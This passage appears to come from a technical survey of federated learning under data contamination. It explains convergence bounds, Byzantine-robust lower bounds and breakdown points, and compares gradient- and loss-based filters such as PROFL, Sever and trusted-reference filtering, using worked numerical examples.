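Zheng and colleagues prove a bound that contains versions of all four parts, though for a harder problem than ordinary federated learning. In their setting, called performative prediction, clients' data respond to the deployed model, as when a navigation app changes the traffic it predicts. This setting has two natural targets. At a stable point, retraining on the data the model has produced gives the same model again. At the performative optimum, the loss is as low as possible once the data's response is taken into account. The two targets can be far apart, and Zheng and colleagues' method, PROFL, is designed to find the performative optimum.

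$D(w)$ is the distribution the data follow when model $w$ is in use, and $J(w)$ is the average loss of $w$ on $D(w)$. The gradient of $J$ has an ordinary part, which measures how the loss changes on the present data, and a second part, which measures how the data would change. Each client estimates the second part by comparing summaries of its data, such as the mean, under its last $H$ models.

If $J$ satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\rho$, and $\eta < 1/\rho$, the proof gives

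$$\mathbb{E}[J(w_T)] - J_{\min} \le (1-\rho\eta)^T \Delta_0 + \frac{1-(1-\rho\eta)^T}{\rho}\Big[E - \tfrac12 g_{\min}^2 + N\eta + S(R-1)^2\eta^2\Big],$$

$$E = (1-\bar\varepsilon)\,\omega_D^2 + \bar\varepsilon\,\big(\omega_D + L\,W_1 + \omega_Q\big)^2 .$$

The first term is what remains of the initial excess loss $\Delta_0$, and each step multiplies it by $1-\rho\eta$.

In the square brackets, $N\eta$ is the error from taking steps of finite length, with $N = L(1+\bar\gamma)(E+G^2)$. Here $G$ is an upper bound on the length of a gradient, $L$ is the sensitivity constant from the previous section, and $\bar\gamma$ measures how strongly the clients' data respond to the model. The last term is the drift, which disappears when the number of local steps per round, $R$, is 1. Its constant $S$ grows when clients' data respond to the model in different ways. Both terms shrink as the step size decreases.

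$E$ is the error in the estimated gradient, and $\omega_D$ and $\omega_Q$ bound the estimation errors on clean and bad samples, respectively. $W_1$ is the largest distance between a client's clean and contaminating distributions. $\bar\varepsilon$ is the share of bad samples among those used in training, which is the residual contamination if a filter runs first.

As $T$ grows, the first (distance) term vanishes and the factor in front of the brackets rises to $1/\rho$, which gives the contamination term its full weight. More steps also weaken the guarantee. It holds with probability at least $1 - T\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the chance of a bad estimate in one step, so a longer run needs more reliable estimates.

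### When a smaller step size makes things worse

A smaller $\eta$ shrinks two of the terms in the brackets, but it can enlarge $E$, because $\omega_D$ and $\omega_Q$ depend on how well clients estimate the response of their data. Lemma 2 in the same paper bounds the squared error of that estimate by

$$4\varepsilon_i F^2 + \frac{32H}{\lambda^2\eta^2}\Big(\varepsilon_i W_1^2 + \frac{c}{n_i} + \omega_{\text{sel}}^2\Big) + \frac{M^2G^4H^6}{\lambda^2}\,\eta^2 .$$

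$F$ and $M$ bound the slope and curvature of the response, respectively, and $\lambda$ measures how varied the recent models are. The sampling error with $n_i$ samples is $c/n_i$, and $\omega_{\text{sel}}$ is the filter's selection error. When $\eta$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the curvature term becomes a hundred times smaller, but the weight on contamination, sampling error and selection error becomes a hundred times larger.

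The client estimates a slope by dividing the change in its data by the change in the model, so small steps magnify the error from any fluctuation in the share of bad samples. Suppose the mean of the clean data rises by 1 for every unit the model rises, and bad samples lie 10 units away from that mean. Two successive models differ by 0.01. If 10% of the samples are bad under the first model and 11% under the second, the extra bad samples shift the mean by about 0.1, which adds about 10 to an estimated slope that should be 1. If the models were 0.1 apart, the same fluctuation would add only about 1. A constant 10% share of bad samples would do much less damage, because most of their effect would cancel in the difference and the estimate would be 0.9.

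Taking a hundred times as many samples would offset the effect of the tenfold cut in $\eta$ on the sampling error, but not on the contamination term, which doesn't depend on $n_i$. A client can't remove the bias by tuning $\eta$ either. An expression of the form $a\eta^2 + b/\eta^2$ is never below $2\sqrt{ab}$, and here $b$ stays positive at any sample size as long as $\varepsilon_i W_1^2$ is positive.

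None of this applies to ordinary FedAvg on fixed data, because it estimates no such slope. Even in the performative setting, it only describes a bound. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, a smaller step size converged more slowly but ended closer to the optimum.

### What the bound leaves open

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, which doesn't prove that any error must remain. In the running example, with fixed data and no estimation error, $L$ and $\rho$ are 1, $W_1$ is 10 and $\bar\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The contamination term is then $0.1 \times 10^2 = 10$, while the true excess loss is 0.5. The proof treats a tenth of the gradient as wrong by 10 and averages the squares, whereas the whole gradient is actually wrong by 1.

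A second weakness is that the bound leaves a gap even when the data are clean, so it cannot show that contamination is responsible for the gap. Setting $\bar\varepsilon = 0$ removes the contamination term, but $\omega_D^2$ remains, and the corollary for clean data still guarantees only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum. Reaching the optimum itself requires the remaining terms to add up to no more than $\tfrac12 g_{\min}^2$, where $g_{\min}^2$ is the smallest expected squared length of the combined gradient at any step. Gradients normally become short near an optimum, so this condition is hard to maintain for long. Zheng and colleagues point out that $g_{\min}$ depends on the training run and cannot be set in advance.

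This hardly matters for plain averaging on fixed data, because the previous section computed the bias directly. The open question is whether a cleverer method could avoid the bias. Ruling that out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every method fails in at least one case.

### Two situations that look the same

A small example illustrates the proof of Farhadkhani and colleagues' lower bound, given above. Ten clients estimate one number $w$ with the loss $\tfrac12(w-x)^2$. Nine hold only the value 0 and one holds only the value 9. At most one client has bad data, and nobody knows which one, if any.

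If the client with the 9 is bad, the honest clients all hold 0 and the right answer is 0. If instead one of the clients with a 0 is bad, the 9 comes from an honest client with unusual data, and the right answer is 1, the mean of eight 0s and a 9. The clients send the same messages in both cases, so any method must give the same answer in both.

| Answer | Excess loss if the 9 is bad | Excess loss if one of the 0s is bad |
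|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (the midpoint) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 (the plain average) | 0.405 | 0.005 |

No answer has a worst case below 0.125. In general, with $f$ bad clients out of $n$, curvature $\mu$ and a limit of $\zeta^2$ on how much honest clients' gradients may differ, the construction gives

$$\frac{\zeta^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-f},$$

which is the order $(f/n)(\zeta^2/\mu)$ of the theorem. The example has $\zeta^2 = 9$.

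Tuning cannot remove the bias here, because the clients send the same ten messages every round, and a client that collects ten thousand samples has ten thousand copies of the same value. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same construction in a lower bound for training that must also hide whether any particular client took part. That bound does not depend on the number of samples per client, because in the worst case each client holds identical copies of one point.

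The bad client in the example merely has the wrong data, so the limit applies to mislabelled or corrupted samples too.

The same argument applies to bad samples scattered within each client's data. Suppose every client holds the same 100 readings, ninety 0s and ten 9s, and ten of the 100 are bad. If the 9s are bad, the answer is 0. If ten of the 0s are bad, the clean readings are eighty 0s and ten 9s, and the answer is 1. The unavoidable excess loss is again 0.125, and it would be the same with 900 zeros and 100 nines if 100 readings were bad. The number of samples per client, $m$, enters the bound only through the bad share $b/m$, which is why the second term of the formula is of order $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$.

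These floors are much lower than the error of plain averaging in the running example. With clean readings of variance 1 and a tenth of each client's readings bad, the floor is about 0.014, while FedAvg ends with an excess loss of 0.5, about 36 times as much. The floor describes the hardest case, in which bad samples imitate rare but genuine ones. The bad readings in the example are ten standard deviations away from the rest, so they are easy to spot, and filtering them out can reduce the loss substantially.

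Farhadkhani and colleagues also give a method that reaches the floor up to a constant. Each client computes a trimmed mean of its samples' gradients, dropping the largest and smallest values in every coordinate, and the server does the same with the clients' updates. The constants are large, though. For the ten clients above, the guarantee allows an excess loss of almost 23, but the trimmed mean returns 0 and its excess loss is at most 0.5.

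More rounds help against wholly bad clients in one case, when all honest clients draw from the same distribution. Then $\zeta$ is zero, and the remaining error that bad clients can cause is of order $(f/n)\,\sigma^2/(\mu T)$. Over many rounds the honest clients' averages converge to the same value, so a client whose average stays away from that value can be identified as bad. With heterogeneous clients this no longer works reliably, because an honest client's average may stay away from it too.

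### How many bad clients are too many

The bounds so far assume that honest gradients never differ by more than $\zeta^2$, wherever the model happens to be. That fails even for ordinary linear regression. If one client has the loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ and another has a loss that doesn't depend on $w$, their gradients are $w$ and 0, and the difference grows without limit as $w$ does. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the differences grow with the honest clients' average gradient:

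$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_{\mathcal H}(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_{\mathcal H}(w)\|^2 .$$

$\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients and $F_{\mathcal H}$ their average loss. The constant $G$ (no longer the cap on gradient length in PROFL) covers the disagreement that remains even at the optimum, and $B$ covers differences in steepness. Under this condition, no method can guarantee a limited error unless

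$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2}, \qquad\text{and then the excess loss is at least}\qquad \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

When $B = 0$, the first condition is the usual requirement that fewer than half of the clients be bad, but when $B^2 = 3$ it requires that fewer than a fifth be bad.

An example with ten clients shows why the breakdown point is one fifth. Two clients have steep losses with a minimum at some distant point $z$, two have equally steep losses with a minimum at 0, and six have almost flat losses with a minimum at 0. Either steep pair may be the bad one. If the pair at 0 is bad, the honest optimum lies close to $z$, because the six flat losses barely shift it. It lies at $0.97z$ if their curvature is a hundredth of the steep losses' curvature. If the pair at $z$ is bad, the honest optimum is 0. Only 20% of the clients are bad, but there are as many of them as there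 are honest clients with steep losses, and the error grows without limit as $z$ moves further away. As the six losses flatten, the spread of the honest gradients approaches three times the square of their mean, so in the limit $B^2$ is 3 and the breakdown point is exactly $1/(2+3)$.

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is always large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, the guarantee holds only when less than 5% of clients are bad. The true $B$ may well be smaller, so a real system may tolerate more bad clients.

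They also tested for the breakdown in an experiment. Ten honest clients trained a simple classifier on the MNIST digits, each holding images of only one digit, while up to nine Byzantine clients sent updates with the sign reversed. Once the Byzantine share passed a quarter, training failed with all four robust aggregation rules they tried. The data split was extreme and the attack was deliberate, so careless labelling would probably do less harm at the same share.

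### Tight bounds from 2025 and 2026

Later work usually measures the error an aggregation rule can introduce with a coefficient $\kappa$. The squared distance between the rule's output and the honest clients' mean is never more than $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. With $f$ bad clients among $n$, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 for one bad client in ten. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collects proven values that are higher. For one bad client in ten, they are 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for the coordinate-wise median and 6.75 for Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours.

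Shi and colleagues divide the final error into an optimisation error, which falls as clients compute more gradients, and a Byzantine error, which does not. They prove that the Byzantine error, measured as the length of the remaining gradient, is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\zeta$ after any number of iterations. They do this by constructing two problems with different minima, and a rule with the given $\kappa$ that returns the same output for both. The result covers methods with momentum, acceleration and large batches, so neither these nor a change of step size can reduce the error below this order. For non-convex losses, they also give a method whose Byzantine error is of this order.

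Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the analysis to clients whose losses differ in steepness. For the squared length of the gradient, they find that training with small batches has a floor of order

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa B^2}\,\big(G^2+\sigma^2\big),$$

provided that $\kappa B^2$ is below 1. They prove matching lower bounds for the heterogeneity term, which contains $G^2$, and for the noise term, which contains $\sigma^2$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the factor in front is 0.1 when $B = 0$, 0.2 when $B^2 = 5$, and 1 when $B^2 = 9$.

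A smaller step size removes gradient noise under plain averaging, but surprisingly, a noise term remains in the floor under a robust rule. Such a rule is guaranteed only to keep its error within a certain fraction of the scatter among honest updates, and in the worst case that error points in the same direction every round. The combined gradient is then biased, and smaller steps still follow it. With momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. These averages scatter less, and Ruan and colleagues prove that using them removes the noise term from the floor but leaves the heterogeneity term.

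They tested this with 17 clients training a small neural network on MNIST. Without an attack, when clients had similar data but used one sample per step, momentum made the robust rules as accurate as an ordinary average. When clients had very different data and used batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules were less accurate than the ordinary average with or without it. The defence alone caused this loss, because robust rules discount honest clients with unusual data. With four Byzantine clients added, momentum helped again but did not close the gap.

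These bounds are tight in a narrower sense than those of Farhadkhani and Allouah. They show that some rule with coefficient $\kappa$ performs as badly as the bound allows. A given rule with the same $\kappa$ may do better on a particular dataset, but we cannot predict this from $\kappa$ alone.

More data per client can relax the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derive the two constants for linear regression instead of assuming them. If each client draws $\tau$ fresh samples per round, $B^2$ falls in proportion to $1/\tau$, so a large enough batch meets the condition for any fixed $\kappa$. The label noise also averages out. However much data the clients draw, a term remains of order $\kappa$ times the squared differences between the honest clients' true parameters. The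 result assumes that all clients' inputs have the same covariance, so every client's loss has the same curvature. This excludes the mixture of steep and flat losses that lowers the breakdown point in the work of Allouah and colleagues.

The remaining term disappears if the clients don't have to agree on a single model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), Toso, Anderson and colleagues let clients share the layers that turn raw inputs into features, while each client fits its own final layer. Their bound for the shared layers has no lasting heterogeneity term. It requires that the right shared features, with a suitable final layer, fit every honest client's data, which removes any disagreement among honest clients over the shared layers. The problem would return if clients' data needed different features. Each client's final layer is also only as good as the data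 that client fits it to, and other clients can give little help in fitting it to a client whose labels are mostly wrong.

### What trusted data would change

The lower bounds of Farhadkhani and Allouah hold for every algorithm that uses only the clients' data, including a filter that runs on the client and sees individual samples. The proofs rely on two situations that look the same in that data, but an algorithm that also has a small set of verified samples can tell them apart.

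For the client with ninety 0s and ten 9s, a clean reading is always 0 if the 9s are bad. If ten of the 0s are bad instead, one clean reading in nine is a 9, and a set of 40 verified readings drawn from the clean distribution would contain no 9 with probability $(8/9)^{40}$, which is less than 1%. A few dozen verified readings are therefore enough to tell the two cases apart, which is not possible even with a million unverified readings.

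Weaker knowledge may also be enough. In the running example, we can identify the bad readings if we know that clean ones have a standard deviation of about 1, because the bad ones lie ten units away. The lower bounds come from cases where we know only a limit on the spread and the bad samples lie where that limit cannot reveal them.

When a client's data may be wholly bad, the verified samples must come from that client or from a collection that includes cases like its own. Forty verified readings from one of the nine clients that hold 0 cannot show whether the tenth client's 9s are genuine. A filter that used those readings as its standard would throw the 9s out in either case, and if the tenth client is honest, it would add a selection error to sound data. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that score updates against clean data on the server, on the grounds that such data are often unavailable.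 A group of hospitals could pay specialists to check a few hundred scans at each site, but a keyboard maker has no comparable way to check what people type on their phones.

Trusted data could also correct a problem that the bounds leave out. The bounds measure error against the average of the honest clients, which excludes a hospital whose labels are all wrong. A method can therefore reach the error floor and still serve that hospital's patients badly. Correct labels for even some of the hospital's scans would bring those patients back into the training data.

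## Experiments that filter samples by their gradients

A client without trusted data can still judge samples by their effect on training. Bad samples move the learned optimum far only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions. Zheng and colleagues designed PROFL's filter to find samples whose gradients have both properties. Each client runs the filter on its own data before every local step.

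### How the filter works

A client starts with the current model and $n$ samples.

1. It computes the gradient $g_j$ of each sample separately, and their average $\bar g$.
2. It subtracts $\bar g$ from every gradient and stacks the results in a matrix $G$, with one row per sample and one column per model parameter.
3. It finds the leading singular direction of $G$, the unit vector $v$ along which the centred gradients are most spread out.
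4. It gives each sample the score $\tau_j = \big((g_j-\bar g)^\top v\big)^2$, the squared length of its centred gradient along $v$.
5. It divides the range from zero to the largest score into $B$ equal bins. Going up from zero, it looks for the first bin that holds less than a share $J_1$ of the samples, and discards every sample that scores at or above that bin's lower edge. If no bin is that sparse, it keeps everything.
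6. It averages the remaining gradients. If the average has changed by less than a share $J_2$ of its previous length, or if at most half of the original samples remain, the filter stops. Otherwise it starts again from step 1 with the remaining samples.

Zheng and colleagues use 50 bins, $J_1 = 0.01$ and $J_2 = 0.05$, so with 500 samples, a bin is sparse if it holds fewer than five. They expect most samples to have low scores and the harmful ones to form a long, thin tail, so the first sparse bin should mark the start of the tail. The client doesn't need to know the contamination fraction.

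To find $v$ with little computation, the client repeatedly multiplies an arbitrary vector by $G$ and its transpose, which turns it towards the leading direction. With $q$ repetitions and $d$ parameters, one pass of the filter takes on the order of $qnd$ operations. In the worst case, each pass removes only one sample, so the total is on the order of $qn^2d$.

For a neural network, memory is probably the bigger obstacle. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, but this filter needs each sample's gradient separately. With 500 samples and a million parameters, $G$ has 500 million entries and takes up about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone.

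### The filter on the running example

A tenth of each client's readings are bad. The bad readings have mean 12, and the clean ones have mean 2. Suppose both groups follow normal distributions with variance 1, and the client has enough readings for a smooth histogram. The model has one parameter, so there is only one direction. A reading $z$ has gradient $w - z$, the average gradient is $w - 3$, and the score is $(z-3)^2$ for every $w$. A typical clean reading scores 1, and a typical bad one scores 81.

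If the largest score is 144, from a reading of 15, each bin is 2.88 wide. The first four bins hold about 68%, 15%, 5% and 1.6% of the readings. The fifth holds about 0.5%, so the cut falls at its lower edge, 11.52, and the client keeps the readings between $-0.39$ and 6.39. This removes almost all the bad readings and about 0.8% of the clean ones. The mean falls from 3 to about 2.02, and the excess loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.0003.

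The remaining 0.02 is selection error. The filter removed the bad readings, but it also discarded some clean ones, all from the low end, because the bad readings had pulled the average up and left low values further from it.

Whether the filter now stops depends on the model. At $w = 0$, the average gradient has changed by about a third, from $-3$ to $-2.02$, so a second pass follows. With the bad readings gone, the largest score is much smaller and so are the bins, which makes it easier for a bin to count as sparse. If the largest remaining reading is 5.5, the second pass discards about 6% of the remaining clean readings. This does no harm, because the discarded readings come almost equally from both ends. The mean moves by less than 1%, to about 2.01, and the filter stops.

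Near the optimum, the filter trims far more readings. At $w = 2$, the second pass changes the average gradient from about $-0.023$ to $-0.007$. This change is tiny in absolute terms but 70% in relative terms, so the filter continues. By the same calculation, it stops only after the sixth pass, when fewer than half of the readings are left. Their mean is still very close to 2 because the clean readings are symmetric, and the client loses only some precision.

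Repeated trimming is harmful when the data are skewed. Suppose that a client's readings are all correct and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, as waiting times often do, and that the largest is 8. Starting from $w = 0$, the first pass discards the largest 4% and lowers the mean to 0.87. The second discards another 12% and lowers it to 0.64. Every pass changes the mean by more than 5%, so the filter continues until more than half of the readings are gone, which leaves a mean of about 0.3.

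Even a single pass can do damage if a client has a small group of unusual but genuine cases. Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients have readings around 1.5 and 5% have readings around 11.5, so the correct mean is 2. If the largest score is again 144, the cutoff is 8.64 and the filter discards the whole small group. The mean drops to about 1.52, and the excess loss is about 0.12, although none of the data were bad. More samples per client would not help, because the filter would discard the same 5% of them.

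*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to removing outliers in federated learning. Readings that are normal for young athletes may look like outliers at a clinic for elderly patients, and a sample that one client discards may be a valuable rare case for another. *FedRG* points out a similar weakness in filters that use the loss, because difficult samples with correct labels often keep a high loss.

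### Sever, the centralised original

PROFL's scores come from *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), a method for data held in one place. *Sever* trains a model to convergence on all the data, computes these scores at the learned parameters, removes some of the high-scoring samples and retrains on the rest. It repeats this until the scores are small enough.

Sever draws its cut-off at random between zero and the largest score, so a sample's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the running example, clean readings score 2 on average and bad ones score 82. Among 100 readings, the 90 clean ones total about 180 and the ten bad ones about 820, so the bad readings make up 82% of the expected removals despite being 10% of the data. Filtering stops once the total score is low enough that clean samples alone could produce it. This test requires a known limit $\sigma^2$ on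 the variance of clean gradients in any direction.

With this rule, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that Sever ends, with probability at least 9/10, at a point where the clean gradient has length of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus the learner's own error. The bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters. The square root comes from bad samples that stay just below the limit. Shifting a share $\varepsilon$ of the gradients by a distance $a$ adds roughly $\varepsilon a^2$ to the variance, so $a$ can reach $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ without raising the variance by more than $\sigma^2$. At that distance, the bad samples shift the average gradient by $\varepsilon \times \sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon = \sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is about 0.32, compared with 1 for the unfiltered running example.

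PROFL replaces the random cut-off with the histogram and does not retrain between passes. That removes the need to know $\sigma$, but Sever's guarantee no longer applies. PROFL's convergence theorem treats the residual contamination as a given quantity, and Zheng and colleagues don't prove that the histogram rule lowers it.

The experiments with Sever used a simpler version, which removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring samples in each round. One task was to predict how strongly drug candidates act on a protein, from 3,084 training compounds with 410 features each. Diakonikolas and colleagues added 10% outliers designed to fool simpler filters. The mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter, because they removed mainly good samples and so increased the share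 of bad ones. These filters ranked samples by their loss, the size of their gradient or their distance from the mean, so the direction of the gradient evidently made a difference.

The second task was to classify emails from the energy company Enron as spam or not. With 1% outliers, Sever's error was at most 7.3% under every attack tried, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives and 3% on clean data. With 3% outliers, its error rose to 13.5% in the worst case. Sever missed some outliers because the model classified them correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero. After Sever removed other outliers and retrained the model, the model misclassified the ones it had missed, and their scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less on the six attacks that had caused the higher error.

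PROFL's repeated passes at one step all use the same model, so they cannot expose samples hidden this way. The filter starts again at the next step with an updated model and may catch them then. In classification, Sever also scored each class separately, which improved its results. PROFL's published algorithm pools the classes, which could make a rare class look like a group of outliers.

### What the PROFL experiments found

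Zheng and colleagues tested the filter during federated training in a simulated pricing task. A company sets prices for several goods to maximise total revenue, and ten retailers act as the clients. Demand falls as prices rise, more steeply at some retailers than at others. With the filter, performance was almost the same as in a run without outliers. Training on the contaminated data without the filter did worse.

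A second set of runs varied the contamination fraction, with 500 samples per client and ten random seeds per setting. The results below are for runs that used 20 repetitions in the search for the leading direction.

| Contamination fraction | Revenue (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 62.90 ± 0.22 |
| 20% | 62.74 ± 0.16 |
| 30% | 60.38 ± 2.75 |

Revenue hardly changes between 10% and 20%, and at 30% it is about 4% lower. The standard deviation also rises more than tenfold, which suggests that the filter worked in most runs and failed in a few. Zheng and colleagues do not report revenue at 0% or without the filter for these runs, so we can't tell how much of the lost revenue the filter recovered. They found that 5 repetitions gave about the same revenue as 50, which reduces the computation needed.

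The next test, on wrong labels, used 1,000 synthetic samples, half positive and half negative, with three features each. Zheng and colleagues flipped some of the positive labels to negative, estimated the gradient in several ways, and measured each estimate's distance from the gradient computed with correct labels. The test involved no federated training, so it shows how well the filter recovers a gradient but not what happens to a model over many rounds.

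| Method | 5% bad | 10% bad | 15% bad | 20% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PROFL's filter | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The plain mean's error grows in proportion to the contamination fraction, as the contamination bias formula predicts. At 20% contamination, the filter removes about 30% of that error. At 5%, it does worse than the plain mean, probably because discarding clean samples adds more error than the few bad ones would have. The error remaining at 20% is large for such easy data, in which the centres of the two classes are almost six standard deviations apart.

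None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for the twelve comparisons that Zheng and colleagues made. The closest is between the filter and the plain mean at 20%, with a corrected $p$-value of 0.094. The uncorrected value is about 0.008, which would have been significant had this been the only comparison. The filter's results also varied more than the plain mean's, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.06 over ten runs at 20%. The filter seems likely to help at the higher fractions, but ten more runs would be more informative than further debate about the $p$-values.

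The other PROFL experiments provide little evidence about contamination. Smaller steps and larger samples brought the model closer to the optimum, but those experiments used clean data, so they don't test whether tuning can remove the contamination bias. Zheng and colleagues also left out contamination when they compared PROFL with an earlier method on two real datasets, one on incomes and one on credit, because the earlier method is sensitive to outliers. The evidence for the filter therefore comes entirely from synthetic data and small models.

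### Bad samples that the filter misses

The filter keeps most bad samples that are close to the clean ones. If the bad readings in the running example had mean 4 instead of 12, the filter would keep about two thirds of them in its first pass, and the overall mean would fall only from 2.2 to about 2.13. Such samples also do less damage, since the excess loss without any filter would be 0.02 instead of 0.5.

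An attacker can aim for this kind of overlap. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), an attacker who chose which labels to flip at each step produced gradients of almost the same length as honest ones, so a filter based on length alone would miss them. PROFL's scores also use direction, but they still depend on the bad gradients differing from the rest.

The filter removes almost nothing from a client whose data are entirely bad, because it compares each sample's gradient with the client's own average. If all the labels at a hospital are wrong in the same way, its gradients are similar, and the filter trims only a few unusual samples. It therefore cannot remove most of the contamination when bad data are concentrated in whole clients, which can be the more damaging case when data are heterogeneous.

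The histogram rule can also fail when bad samples are still a minority. With 40% bad readings in the running example, the overall mean is 6, far from both groups. If the largest score is 81, the first bin covers readings within 1.27 of that mean and holds only about 0.2% of the data. Because this first bin is already sparse, the published rule sets the cutoff at zero and discards every sample. A working program would need an extra rule for this case.

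A gradient score is only one possible signal for finding bad samples, and different kinds of damage show up in different signals. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) reports that, within a single client, the loss separated flipped labels from correct ones well, while measures of the model's uncertainty did no better than chance.

### Filters that compare gradients with a reference

Some federated methods score gradients against a small outside dataset instead of the client's own average gradient. *Gradient Coreset for Federated Learning* (2024) assumes that the server holds a small validation set. Each client uses gradients to select a less noisy subset of its data and trains on it.

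*CLUES* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to fine-tuning large language models on private data. It takes the inner product of each sample's gradient with the gradient on a shared anchor dataset, and sums these products over training. A positive product means that a small step on the sample would also lower the loss on the anchor data. In the running example, suppose the anchor readings have mean 2 and the model is at 3. The anchor gradient is then $+1$. A typical clean reading has gradient $+1$, which gives a product of $+1$, and a typical bad reading has gradient $-9$, which gives a product of $-9$.

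This comparison can expose a client whose data are all bad, because the standard comes from outside the client. Zhao and colleagues also apply one threshold to all clients, so a client with poor data loses more samples than one with good data. The project's web page, *CLUES* (2024), reports improvements of up to 67.3% on medical and financial question answering. Like any trusted data, the anchor dataset must include cases similar to each client's own.

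Two other approaches avoid deleting samples. Wang and colleagues reweight them, giving each sample a weight that grows exponentially with its loss minus a suspicion score. High-loss samples get more weight because the method also prepares the model for unfavourable shifts in the data. A mislabelled sample with a high loss therefore gains influence unless its suspicion score is high enough to offset the loss. The server has to supply the scoring rule, for example by flagging physiologically implausible biomarker values, so this method needs outside knowledge too.

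*FedSIR* (2026) also uses singular vectors, but computes them from the model's features for each class. It first identifies clients with clean labels, then uses their features to infer correct labels for samples at the noisy clients. Relabelling keeps unusual patients from a hospital with noisy labels in the training data, if the clean clients' features also fit those patients.

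## Experiments that filter samples by their loss or label

Filtering by loss takes a client far less memory than filtering by gradient, because each sample's loss is a single number. In the experiments with Sever, filters that ranked samples by loss did badly against outliers designed to evade them. Ordinary wrong labels are easier to detect, because a label that conflicts with what the model has learned from other samples normally produces a high loss. Most filters in federated learning rely on this loss or on the predicted probabilities used to compute it.

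### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose a filter catches a share $r$ of the bad samples and wrongly discards a share $q$ of the clean ones. The residual contamination is then

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon(1-r)}{\varepsilon(1-r) + (1-\varepsilon)(1-q)}.$$

If 1,000 of 10,000 readings are bad, a filter that removes 90% of the bad readings and 2% of the clean ones keeps 100 bad and 8,820 clean readings. The contamination fraction falls from 10% to about 1.1%. In the running example, where clean readings average 2 and bad ones 12, the shift in the minimum shrinks from 1 to about 0.11, and the excess loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.006.

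The same filter is less impressive at other contamination fractions. If 40% of the readings are bad to begin with, 6.4% of those it keeps are still bad. If 1% are bad, it discards 198 clean readings to remove 90 bad ones.

All of this assumes the filter discards clean samples at random. If the discarded 2% are the patients with one rare disease, the training data no longer includes that disease. The model would then miss all of those patients, but average accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

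### Scoring samples with a trusted reference model

In *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (2020), Tuor, Wang and colleagues filter samples once, before federated training starts. They assume that whoever commissions the model has a small, correctly labeled dataset.

1. The owner trains a reference model on one part of the trusted data and computes its loss on each sample in the other part.
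2. Every client downloads the reference model and computes the loss of each of its own samples.
3. The server pools the clients' losses, compares them with the trusted losses and chooses one threshold for everyone.
4. Each client drops the samples above the threshold, and ordinary FedAvg begins with the rest.

The threshold $\lambda^*$ is the cut-off that makes the clients' remaining losses look most like the trusted ones:

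$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda\, \sup_x \big|F_V(x) - F_P^{\lambda}(x)\big|.$$

$F_V(x)$ is the share of trusted losses that are at most $x$, and $F_P^\lambda(x)$ is the same share for the clients' losses that remain after the server removes those above $\lambda$. Suppose that trusted losses are spread evenly between 0 and 2, as are half of the clients' losses, while the other half are spread evenly between 2 and 6. The largest gap between the two curves is 0.33 with a cut at 4 and 0.5 with a cut at 1, but there is no gap with a cut at 2. The server can therefore find the right threshold, 2, without knowing the contamination fraction.

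The main tests used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, with 370 clients that each held one writer's characters. Tuor and colleagues contaminated it in three ways: adding an equal number of characters from another dataset, adding an equal number of unrelated object photographs, or changing labels at three quarters of the clients until about 37.5% of all labels were wrong. In every case, training on the filtered data gave results very close to training on the clean samples alone. Across their experiments, the gain over unfiltered training reached 25%. The filter also worked when 75% of the training data were irrelevant images. On FEMNIST, a trusted set of 1%, or about 700 characters (11 per class), was enough.

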